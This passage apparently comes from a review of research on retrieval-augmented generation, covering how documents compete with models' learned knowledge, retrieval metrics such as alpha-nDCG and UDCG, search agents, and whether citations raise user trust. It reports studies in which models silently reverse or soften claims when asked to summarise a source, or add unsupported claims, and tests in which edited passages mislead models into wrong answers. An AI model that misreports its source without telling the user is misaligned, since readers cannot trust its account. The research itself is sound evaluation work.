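Irrelevant text can have this effect even without such a strict rule. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study of six models. In over 60 percent of cases, adding a passage stopped the models from giving an answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant. GPT-3.5 behaved differently in Chen's study, perhaps because its prompt called for a long answer and did not forbid the use of outside knowledge.

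Often a passage is relevant but covers only part of the question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models on such passages without telling them to stay within the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71 percent of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90 percent. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut these figures to 0 and 6 percent. Unsupported claims can make an answer look complete even when retrieval has missed something, so a user may not notice that the passage covered only part of the question.

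A passage competes most directly with what the model learned in training when the two contradict each other. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited passages to support a wrong answer and counted how often each model switched to that answer on questions it had got right without documents. One edit changed the supported answer from "Tomb Raider" to "Uncharted". One prompt told the model to follow the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let it reject them.

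| Systems, on trivia questions | Switched when told to trust the documents | Switched when free to overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| Average of seven models available through an API | 22% | 10% |
| Average of four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48% | 38% |

The edited passage is as relevant to the question's topic as the original. A model that follows it gives a wrong answer grounded in the passage, while one that doesn't follow it gives a correct answer that the passage doesn't support. The strongest models mostly did not switch to the passage's answer, even when prompted to trust the documents.

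These percentages describe what happens in a conflict and don't measure how common conflicts are. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a summary of a conference keynote, such conflicts are rare in the text that real systems retrieve.

### Departures that depend on the claim

Models can also depart from a document when asked only to report what it says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document, that presented a claim as the finding of a large scientific study. The documents in each pair differed only in the claim. One might conclude that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence.

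They call a summary faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. Softening the claim, correcting it, reversing it or refusing the task all count as unfaithful. The gap between the two versions shows how much the model's treatment of a document depends on the claim.

| Model | Faithful when the claim fits what the model learned | Faithful when the claim conflicts with it | Gap in percentage points |
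|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column show that the models could do the task. Across all 22 models, the average gap was 30.7 points for harmful misinformation and stereotypes, 16.8 points for false facts and mathematics, and close to zero for contested political, moral and scientific questions. The models departed from a document mainly when they had a firm answer of their own.

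The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked a question about the document, which is closer to what a RAG system does than requesting a summary. In that test, the average gap for the 19 openly available models was 30.6 points on the harmful claims and 9.5 points on the false facts and mathematics.

The paper's subtitle refers to models that "silently override" their sources, which describes some of the models better than others. On the documents with harmful claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6 percent of the time, which a reader can see, and reversed the claim without notice only 1.3 percent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9 percent of cases after one stage of its training, and a reader who had only the summary couldn't tell.

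That stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Tulu's overall gap rose from 4.2 points before it to 31.2 points after. Training a model to produce preferred answers can therefore make it less faithful to the document. The effect seems to depend a good deal on the choice of pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs for a smaller model so that faithful summaries counted as better, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

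Another language model judged the summaries. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators on all 100 summaries they checked, at least about whether each was faithful, so the scoring looks sound. The documents are not very typical of what a RAG system retrieves, since few false claims are presented as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers also tested 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, seven models were unfaithful to between 37 and 46 percent of the posts, mostly by softening the claims and almost never by reversing them.

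Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where a user asks what a source contains. People usually ask a RAG system about the world instead. If a parent asks how a baby should sleep and the system retrieves the document that recommends stomach sleeping, the parent is much better off with a model that departs from it.

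## Whether more relevant retrieval gives fuller and more accurate answers

Most improvements to a search component change the results far less than replacing them with random documents does. Several studies have tested how these smaller improvements affect the answer, by measuring how much of the needed information it contains or by checking whether it is correct. None of them asked readers which answer they preferred, so they can show only whether better documents lead to fuller or more accurate answers.

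More relevant documents usually improve the answer, though by very different amounts. Relevance helps most when a single good passage can answer the question and the generator has room for only a few passages. It predicts answer quality less well when an answer has many parts, because ten relevant documents may all repeat the same facts. A passage that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer can even make the response worse.

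### Scoring documents for what they add

Suppose a complete answer to a question has four nuggets, A, B, C and D. Document 1 contains A and B, document 2 repeats them, and document 3 contains C and D. An assessor gives all three documents a relevance grade of 1.

nDCG divides the grade of the document in second place by log₂ 3. If the generator reads only two documents, documents 1 and 2 therefore give a total of 1 + 1/log₂ 3, or 1.63, and so do documents 1 and 3. Both pairs have a perfect nDCG of 1, although documents 1 and 2 together contain only half of the information.

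A variant called α-nDCG (alpha-nDCG) counts nuggets instead of grades and gives less credit for repeats:

α-DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), where gᵢ = Σ (1 − α)^r over the nuggets in document i

Here r is the number of higher-ranked documents that already contain the nugget, and α sets the penalty for repetition. At α = 0 there is no penalty, and at α = 1 a repeated nugget is worth nothing. With α at 0.5, document 1 earns 2 points. Document 2 then earns only half a point for each of its two nuggets, while document 3 earns the full 2 points:

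- Document 1, then document 2: 2 + 1/log₂ 3 = 2.63
- Document 1, then document 3: 2 + 2/log₂ 3 = 3.26

The best possible total for two documents is 3.26, so the final scores are 0.81 and 1. Unlike nDCG, α-nDCG gives a higher score to the pair that would support a complete answer.

### Fifteen search set-ups and four pipelines

Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of score in *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage*. They built 15 search set-ups by using each of five ways of finding documents alone or with one of two rerankers, which are models that re-sort the top 100 results. The weakest set-up was BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, without a reranker.

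The team used two TREC collections. One has 19 report requests, each a paragraph describing what the user needs to know, and more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The other has 55 shorter questions that a single web document can often answer, such as why trade-offs matter to a business's success.

Four pipelines turned the search results into answers:

- **GPT Researcher with one query** searches once, with the user's own request.
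- **GPT Researcher with three queries** adds two queries that the model writes itself.
- **Bullet List** writes ten queries, takes five documents for each, extracts the main facts and groups them.
- **LangGraph** searches, looks for gaps in what it has found, and searches again before it drafts and revises the answer. It was expensive to run, so the team used it only for the report requests.

All four systems used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and could process up to 50 documents. An LLM judge then measured coverage, the share of the nuggets that each answer contained. A nugget counted only if the answer cited a document that contained it. This rule makes coverage depend on the search component, because a system can't cite a document it never found, and a true statement based only on the model's training doesn't count without a suitable citation.

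### Predicting one answer and choosing a search component

The table shows how well each retrieval score predicted coverage. In the "per question" columns, each combination of question and search set-up is a separate data point. In the "across set-ups" columns, each set-up is one data point, with its scores averaged over all questions.

| Questions and pipeline | Relevance nDCG, per question | α-nDCG, per question | Relevance nDCG, across set-ups | α-nDCG, across set-ups |
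|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report requests, one query | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Report requests, three queries | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Report requests, Bullet List | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Report requests, LangGraph | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Short questions, one query | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Short questions, three queries | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Short questions, Bullet List | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

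For individual report requests, document relevance barely predicted the answer's coverage, even though assessors for this collection had graded how useful each document would be for writing the report, which is closer to what a generator needs than topical relevance. But they graded one document at a time, so a useful document could still repeat what the others contained. The α-nDCG score predicted coverage better, but it accounted for only 7 to 31 percent of the variation.

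For the short questions, relevance did nearly as well as α-nDCG. Samuel and colleagues suggest that one very relevant document is often enough to answer these questions, so there is less need for documents that complement one another.

Each figure for individual report requests is based on 285 data points, but is less certain than that number suggests because the points come from only 19 requests, and some requests are easier than others. In the worst case, the data are only as informative as 19 independent points, and the 95 percent interval around 0.56 would run from 0.14 to 0.81.

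Relevance looks far more useful when scores are averaged over all the requests, which removes the differences between easy and hard ones. With one query, its correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.85. Some of that increase comes from plain BM25, which did much worse than the other set-ups, but the published scores still give a correlation of about 0.74 without it. A team with a simple pipeline can therefore use relevance to choose a search component, but not to predict which reports will be incomplete.

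Samuel and colleagues recommend coverage scores such as α-nDCG over relevance scores. Their results for individual report requests support this, but for comparing set-ups, relevance equals or beats α-nDCG in five of the seven rows. Each of these set-up comparisons has only 15 data points, so a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be chance.

In the three-query row for short questions, BM25 with one of the rerankers had a coverage of 0.26, while all 14 other set-ups were above 0.5. That run may have gone wrong. Without it, the correlation with relevance rises from 0.51 to about 0.78.

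The team repeated the analysis of the report requests with a second LLM judge, which credited nuggets even without a citation. For the one-query pipeline, the correlations across set-ups fell to 0.69 for relevance and 0.68 for α-nDCG. The link therefore does not depend on the citation rule, though the rule may have strengthened it somewhat.

The pattern was different in another test, where a model used videos to write articles about news events. Search set-ups with higher relevance scores tended to produce more accurate articles (a correlation of 0.65) but less complete ones (−0.68). The loss was small, since completeness ranged only from 87 to 91 percent. The model probably knew about the events already, as they were major news from 2015 to 2023. If so, the videos would mainly have helped it check facts rather than find new ones.

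### Systems that search more than once

The link between the search component and the answer was weakest for LangGraph, which keeps searching until it judges that it has enough. Its reports covered 49.0 percent of the nuggets both with plain BM25 and with one of the better set-ups, whose α-nDCG was nearly twice as high. Across all 15 set-ups, LangGraph's reports covered slightly less than the one-query pipeline's, averaging 54.1 percent against 55.7 percent. Bullet List reached 57.0 percent even with plain BM25, so its ten varied queries seem to have made up for much of the weakness of keyword search.

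Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, found a similar effect with questions that need several kinds of evidence. BM25 did badly with a single search but became competitive when an agent, a model that plans its own searches, could send follow-up queries. The agent could try different words when the first ones didn't match the documents.

Repeated searching doesn't always make up for a weak retriever. The benchmark *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) has 830 very hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Replacing BM25 with a stronger retriever raised the accuracy of every model tested, from 55.9 to 70.1 percent for GPT-5 and from 15.5 to 36.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.

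In the same benchmark, GPT-5's extra searches narrowed the relative gap between the retrievers. With the full question as the query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2 percent of the documents that people had marked as evidence, and the stronger retriever's contained 14.5 percent. GPT-5 ran more than 20 searches per question, and in total it found 61.7 percent of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0 percent with the stronger retriever. Its accuracy was still 14 points higher with the stronger retriever.

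Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six newer agents on these questions with the same retriever. Agents that had found more of the evidence by their 25th search were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.99. Six agents are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the pattern also held when comparing different agents on the same question. Agents were usually right if they found a document sufficient for the answer and almost never right if they didn't.

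The two studies scored different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the LangGraph one. Samuel and colleagues scored the search component on the user's original request, but LangGraph then wrote its own queries. Liu and colleagues scored the documents each agent collected. A team whose system searches repeatedly should therefore score everything the system collects, because the first search's results may be a poor guide to the final answer.

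Finding the evidence also does not guarantee a correct answer. For five of the six agents, 36 to 48 percent of errors came on questions where the agent had found a sufficient document, so a better search component would not have fixed them. For the sixth agent, the figure was 52 percent.

### Related passages that mislead

Zhang and colleagues trace the distinction between relevance and utility to William Cooper, who in 1971 separated whether information is about the subject of a query from whether it is useful to the person asking. In a RAG system, a model uses the documents to generate the answer, so their utility depends on that model. A passage adds little if the model can supply the same information without it or if another passage in the prompt contains it. A passage can also have negative utility if it leads the model to a wrong answer.

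Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Relevance*, give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. One document says his horse was grey, and another says his wife's horse was brown. The second is closely related to the question, so a search component may well retrieve it, but a model could then wrongly answer that his horse was brown.

In one test, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, got 56.4 percent of the questions right when the prompt contained only the document with the answer. Adding one related but unhelpful document lowered this to 42.8 percent, and adding 18 of them lowered it to 37.8 percent.

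Random documents did not do the same damage. In a second experiment, where the prompt did not always include the right document, the model answered 18.7 percent of questions correctly with four retrieved documents and 25.3 percent with 15 random ones added. The researchers suggest that the random text helped the model focus on the useful passages, but they did not test that explanation, and a newer model might not respond the same way.

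*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) describes a similar comparison. Each prompt contained one document with the answer and four others, which were either search results or random documents. When only one of the two prompts led to a right answer, it was the one with the more relevant documents just 23.8 percent of the time in one test and 22.5 percent in another. On these questions, picking the prompt with the higher relevance score would have been worse than choosing at random. The figures exclude questions on which both prompts gave the same result, so they don't show how often irrelevant documents are better overall.

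### Measuring how much a passage misleads

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, turned this problem into a measure. They give a model one passage, tell it to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and calculate the probability that it answers anyway. The utility of passage p for question q is:

u(q, p) = R × (1 − probability of declining)

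R is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. To use invented figures, a passage that gives the right colour for Napoleon's horse might lead the model to answer 95 percent of the time, for a utility of 0.95. The passage about his wife's horse might lead it to answer 80 percent of the time, for −0.80, and a passage about French cooking 2 percent of the time, for −0.02. A simple relevance label would treat the last two passages as equally irrelevant.

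The team tested whether this difference matters by giving six models one passage with the answer and four without it. Replacing four weakly misleading passages with four strongly misleading ones lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Even the largest model, Llama 70B, fell from 90.3 to 83.5 percent. Relevance scores such as nDCG don't change when the passages are swapped, because the number and position of the relevant passages stay the same.

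The researchers' own score, UDCG, includes the harm. For k passages, it is:

UDCG = σ( (sum of the positive utilities + γ × sum of the negative utilities) / k )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The weight γ, which the team set to 1/3, determines how much misleading passages count. If one passage has a utility of 0.9 and the other four have −0.1 each, the value inside the brackets is (0.9 − 0.4/3) / 5, or about 0.15, and the score is 0.54. If the other four have −0.9 each, the value is −0.06 and the score falls to 0.485.

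To test the score, the team made ten sets of five passages for each question and checked whether better-scoring sets led to better answers. Averaged over all six models and five datasets, the rank correlation with answer quality was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.64 for UDCG, and 0.58 for a simple count of the relevant passages, regardless of their position. So more than a third of the improvement over nDCG came from dropping the assumption that passages lower in the list have less effect on the generator, as they would on a person reading search results.

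The experiment made all of these scores look more predictive than they would be in many real systems. The team counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage, so models got no credit for answering from what they had learned in training. Half of the sets had no relevant passage, which meant that no answer based on them could count as correct.

Another of the team's tests shows that even when search ranks every relevant passage first, the irrelevant passages included after them can affect the answers. For each question, the team retrieved 25 passages and chose the best five, either by relevance alone or by utility. Both methods put every relevant passage ahead of the irrelevant ones, so they differed mainly in which irrelevant passages they included. For Llama 70B, choosing by utility raised the share of correct answers only from 78.4 to 80.2 percent, but it cut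 wrong answers from 9.5 to 3.0 percent, as the model declined to answer more often. Trappolini and colleagues consider this safer in fields such as medicine, but a user who wants an answer may not be pleased.

### How much of the relevance reaches the answer

The ideal way to measure utility would be to compare the answer with the one the model would have given without any documents. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, did this with Llama 3 8B on two sets of TREC questions, 97 in all. They defined utility as the relative change in quality:

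utility = (quality with documents − quality without) / quality without

The table gives the average change when the model received five documents.

| Documents in the prompt | 2019 questions | 2020 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only irrelevant ones | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| BM25's top results | +10.0% | +12.0% |
| Top results from a stronger model, MonoT5 | +9.9% | +15.5% |
| Only relevant ones | +12.5% | +15.0% |

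Replacing irrelevant documents with BM25's results made a large difference, but upgrading from a good search component to a perfect one made very little. A team that already has a decent search component may therefore see little change in its answers after months of work on relevance.

For individual questions, the correlation between nDCG and utility was positive but small, and it shrank as the number of documents in the prompt rose towards 15. Tian and colleagues found questions where highly relevant documents hardly improved the answer, but none where documents of low relevance improved it a lot.

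The measure of quality favours relevant documents, however. The TREC collections have no model answers, so the researchers used BERTScore to compare each answer with the closest relevant document. In the "only relevant" condition, the model had some of those documents in its prompt and could score well by copying them, so the scores may overstate the benefit to a reader.

### Choosing a few documents from many

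A generator can usually read only some of the documents that a search returns. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing those documents by relevance makes answers more accurate. A language model rated every candidate from 0 to 5, and the generator received the five with the highest ratings. In the comparison system, the generator received the first five in their original order. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison tests the effect of relevance more directly than a correlation can.

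Averaged over five models, choosing by relevance raised accuracy on all three main benchmarks:

- by 3.3 percentage points where web pages contradicted each other
- by 1.0 point where several people or things shared a name
- by 2.7 points on ordinary questions with Wikipedia passages

The 95 percent intervals all exclude zero, although the first, from 0.3 to 6.4 points, comes close to it. Mistral 7B, however, lost 2.1 points on the contradictory web pages, though a drop that small could be chance. On the benchmark with shared names, more than half of the questions came with five documents or fewer, so there was often no choice to make.

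Selection helped most when the prompt had room for only a few documents. On the contradictory web pages, it raised the accuracy of Llama 70B from 59.9 to 71.3 percent when the prompt held three documents, but only from 74.7 to 76.8 percent when it held ten, which was enough for nearly every candidate. The benefit remained when the chosen documents were put back in their original order, so it came mainly from the choice of documents rather than their order. Asking for three ratings per document instead of one brought no reliable improvement.

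This experiment used a strict definition of relevance. The instructions were to judge whether a passage offered evidence that could directly help answer the question, and a passage that only shared keywords with it got a low rating. That is close to what Zhang and colleagues call utility, so the gains don't show that retrieving passages on the right topic would be enough. The questions also had short answers. Lee and colleagues point out that a study of longer answers would need to measure how completely the chosen documents cover the question.

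A last experiment mixed genuine evidence with five unhelpful passages per question. In some prompts these came from unrelated questions, and in others a model had written them to support a plausible wrong answer. Without selection, Mistral 7B answered 71.4 percent of the questions correctly with the unrelated passages and 41.6 percent with the false ones. Selecting passages by relevance raised these figures to 78.2 and 47.8 percent. Accuracy was still about 30 points lower with the false passages, because a passage that gives the wrong answer can look just as relevant as one that gives the right answer.

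## Two experiments on sources and trust

Users prefer a fuller or more accurate answer only if they notice the difference. Two experiments tested what people notice about an answer's sources. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) changed the material behind the answers. Readers seldom picked the better-sourced answer until a note pointed out its advantages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and changed the citations beside them. Citations raised trust a little, even though few people looked at them.

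Both experiments measured trust, which is different from preference. Łajewska and Balog treat trust as a belief that the information is credible and factually correct, whereas usefulness depends on qualities such as clarity and format. Someone who asks for the best Marvel film may trust a list of critics' scores more but prefer a reply that makes a bold recommendation. Trust would probably matter more for a medical question. These results therefore apply to votes only to the extent that people vote for answers they trust.

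### Two answers to thirty questions

Łajewska and Balog took 30 questions from a TREC collection of conversations with a search assistant. One was about how Ponzi schemes compare with similar frauds, and another was about the best Marvel film. Each question had two answers. The better one came from relevant passages that covered much of the question. For 10 of the questions, the weaker answer came from partly relevant passages that covered only one aspect of the topic. For the other 20, a language model wrote the weaker answer using only what it had learned in training.

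Ten people judged each pair, which gave 300 comparisons. They saw the two answers in random order and responded to "Which response do you trust more?" on a five-point scale. Then they saw the same pair with an explanation beside each answer and responded to the question again. They wrote their reasons both times.

Each type of explanation went with 10 of the questions:

| Type of explanation | Beside the better answer | Beside the weaker answer |
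|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | A note that the answer has "no traceable origin" |
| Factual grounding | Supporting passages, linked to individual statements | A note that the answer is "not supported by verifiable references" |
| Information coverage | A note that the answer covers several aspects of the topic | A note that it covers only one, with keywords for what it may have missed |

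All the explanations were true. People chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of the 300 comparisons (28 percent) without the explanations and in 165 (55 percent) with them.

In the other 216 comparisons of the first round, people either chose the weaker answer or trusted both equally. People later switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 69 cases, so at least 69 of the 216 were choices of the weaker answer. The better answer's total rose by 81, so at least 12 ties must also have become choices of the better answer. In the first round, people therefore chose the weaker answer between 69 and 204 times.

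At one end of that range, the better answer led by 84 to 69 and nearly half of the comparisons were ties. At the other, it lost by 204 to 84. The figure of 84 therefore shows that people seldom recognised the better answer, but not that they usually trusted the weaker one more.

In 135 comparisons, people still trusted the worse answer at least as much as the better one, even though they had just read an explanation of how the worse answer lacked sources or left things out.

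### What people said about their choices

In written comments, many people said they favoured the weaker answer because it was clearer or easier to act on. One praised a reply for its "practical, named resources". Specific examples also made answers seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were factual. The educators in the tutoring study may have liked the memory aid for a similar reason, since it gave the student something to use.

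People valued breadth only when it helped with the question, and otherwise found it distracting. One person judging answers about meat dishes saw no benefit in a reply that took a broader view. This is a practical problem for teams trying to improve coverage, because the extra information has to be something the reader wanted.

Opinions on sources depended on the subject. One person wrote that one answer's numbers could not be verified without citations, while the other answer quoted sources that looked authoritative. Another wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Prior knowledge also mattered. Some people who knew nothing about a topic saw no real difference between the answers, while others relied on what they already knew and paid little attention to the explanations.

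Comments like these show the reasons people were willing to give, which may not be the ones that influenced them. Łajewska and Balog did not measure how much participants knew about the topics, so they describe that part of the analysis as indicative.

### How much the explanations prove

Participants read explicit explanations of what was wrong with the weaker answer, then had to answer the same question again. Some may have changed their choice because the researchers seemed to expect it. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so it is unclear how often people would have changed their minds anyway. The experiment also didn't test false explanations. If false criticism of the better answer had shifted people's preferences as much, the result would mainly show that people trust the explanations they are given.

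*Evaluating the False Trust…* (2026) reports that explanations of an AI's answer, including its written reasoning, made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Łajewska and Balog's notes resemble those two-sided arguments in one respect, because they disclosed weaknesses as well as strengths. A company that writes notes about its own product has less reason to disclose weaknesses.

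"Better" describes how the researchers produced an answer, so a person who trusts an answer from parametric knowledge has not necessarily made a mistake. Only the 10 coverage questions varied the relevance of the passages, and their less relevant passages were also narrower. The other 20 questions compared retrieval with no retrieval. The overall result of 84 in 300 combines both comparisons, so it does not isolate the effect of relevance on trust.

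Only 21 crowd workers took part, and six of them completed every set of tasks, supplying 180 of the 300 judgements. The researchers also checked attention by asking which aspects of the topic each answer covered. Workers got this right in 425 of 600 cases. Łajewska and Balog call that high, but it means workers misjudged the content of an answer nearly three times in ten.

For the same reason, the differences between the types of explanation are uncertain. In 100 comparisons each, factual grounding moved people from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 cases, source attribution in 23 and information coverage in 19. A gap of eight cases could easily be chance, and the questions differed between types. Łajewska and Balog suggest that the coverage notes had less effect because readers can judge breadth from the answer itself. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the notes about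 sources had more effect, since readers can't tell from the wording alone where a statement came from.

### Citations attached after the answer

Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect trust when they have no influence on the answer. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each person ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers without retrieving anything, and the researchers cut any answer longer than three sentences.

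Throughout the experiment, each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. To find citations, the program sent the finished answer to Google and took the top results. Some people saw these "valid" citations, while others saw web addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as numbers in brackets, and people could see the address only by moving the mouse over the number. People then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

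| Citations shown | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

The groups given one or five citations both trusted the answers significantly more than the group given none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. This helps in interpreting public votes, where heavily cited answers may differ from others in many ways besides the number of citations.

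The gain from citations was small compared with how much individual ratings varied. It was less than a fifth of the standard deviation, which was about 2.3 points. Trust was already high without citations. The type of question mattered about as much, since trust ratings were 0.37 points higher for factual questions than for others, and 0.31 points higher for political ones. Ding and colleagues suspect that people phrased political questions to fit what they already believed.

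A small design flaw could have contributed to the effect. Searching for citations slowed the program slightly, so people in the citation groups waited longer for their answers. They may have taken the delay as a sign that the program was doing more work.

Łajewska and Balog changed the sources an answer was built on, which also changed its wording, level of detail and probably its style. Their first round shows whether better sources make an answer seem more trustworthy when the reader sees only the text. Ding and colleagues used the same method to write answers for all participants, so their experiment shows the effect of a citation separately from the effect of how the answer was written. It can't show whether people trust answers from a RAG system more, because the cited pages had no effect on the text.

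Even the "valid" citations may not have supported the answers. They were the top search results, and the researchers do not report checking whether each page backed the statements beside it.

### Whether random citations beat none

According to the paper's abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. The evidence for this is indirect, but if the claim is true, a system could gain trust from links to pages that have nothing to do with the answer.

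In a regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but trust was 0.27 points lower when the citation was random rather than valid. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The gain looks larger in the plain averages. Answers with citations averaged 8.14, and 110 of the 197 people who saw them got valid citations. If answers with valid citations scored 0.27 points higher than those with random ones, the random group must have averaged about 7.99.

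| Citations | Gain over none, from the regression | Gain over none, from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.26 |

It is unclear why the two methods give such different results, since the groups were random and the regression adjusts only for traits such as age and education. The margin of error for random citations is about 0.2 points either way, even if every rating is independent, so the gain could be zero by the first method and is only just distinguishable from zero by the second.

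The ratings were not independent, because each person gave about ten of them and some people are more trusting than others. The researchers' regression did not account for this. If a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, the margins of error would be about 1.7 times as large. With that correction, the overall benefit of citations would probably still be significant, but the gap between valid and random citations would no longer be.

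The 0.27-point gap in average trust also seems too large for random citations to fully explain. People could not tell a random citation from a valid one without moving the mouse over it, and they did that for only about one answer in ten. Those checks alone could have produced the gap only if each had lowered trust in the answer by about 2.7 points. But the answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55, only about 0.7 points below the likely average for valid citations. Trust in later answers did not fall noticeably either. Much of the gap was therefore probably due to differences between the people in the two groups.

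The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only once, and the random-citation group includes only answers whose citations people checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). But people who check a citation may already be suspicious, so this result is weak evidence about people who don't check.

An unchecked random citation probably raised trust about as much as an unchecked valid one, since the two looked the same on the screen, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, has a public dataset, so other researchers could make the missing comparison and account for the repeated ratings.

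### A larger test with identical answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with broadly similar results. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search to nine set questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The wording of each answer was the same for everyone, but only some people saw it with clickable references.

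References significantly increased trust and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend. It made no difference whether all the references were valid or some were broken or invented. But Li and Aral replaced only one reference in each of seven of the nine answers, and left the other two unchanged because they already contained invented references. Their result therefore doesn't show that people would overlook bad references throughout an answer. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, replaced every citation in their random condition.

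The benefit also varied by subject. It was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six subjects. People without a college degree responded more strongly to references than people with one.

In another part of the experiment, some people saw answers with coloured highlighting. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. People trusted the highlighted answer less than the same answer without highlighting, even when it included green as well as orange. Łajewska and Balog's explanations helped the better answer because people saw it beside a weaker one. When a product shows only one answer, admitting the answer's gaps may make people trust it less, and a team that judges its product by users' ratings would then have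 a reason to hide those gaps.

Information unrelated to sources also changed people's trust. The researchers showed some answers with a percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful, but they had picked this number at random. People trusted an answer more when the number was high than when it was low.

### How often people look at the sources

People can react to bad citation support only if they look at the source. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 percent. Even moving the mouse over a citation number to see the source's address counted as checking, so some of these checks may have been accidental.

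Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, though each person did so rarely. Among people who saw five citations, 58 percent checked at least one, compared with 25 percent of those who saw only one. A mouse is more likely to land on one of five citation numbers by chance, so this difference doesn't prove that people with more citations were more careful.

Checking sources was associated with lower trust. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that sceptical people check more, in line with a philosophical account of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. But checking might also lower trust, if a person trusts an answer until they see that the cited address is irrelevant. People rated their trust after any checking, so the correlation can't separate the two explanations.

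Other studies used stricter definitions or more natural settings. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and recorded their mouse movements and clicks. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them, so it shows what people do without an assigned task.

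| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Moving the mouse over a reference | At most about 22%, depending on the chatbot |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference | At most about 12%, depending on the chatbot |
| Pew Research Center | Clicking on a link in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |

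The students opened few references, although the researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots that gave poorer references. The exact percentages are unreliable with only 12 students, but the low level of checking fits the other results.

Pew's figure is slightly too low because its method recorded at most three of the links in each summary. People also have little reason to open a source for many searches, such as looking up the height of a mountain.

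*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four layouts for showing sources in an experiment with 394 people. People moved their mouse over sources substantially more when the layout made the sources easy to see, but they rarely clicked on them in any layout. The layout had little effect on how people rated the experience.

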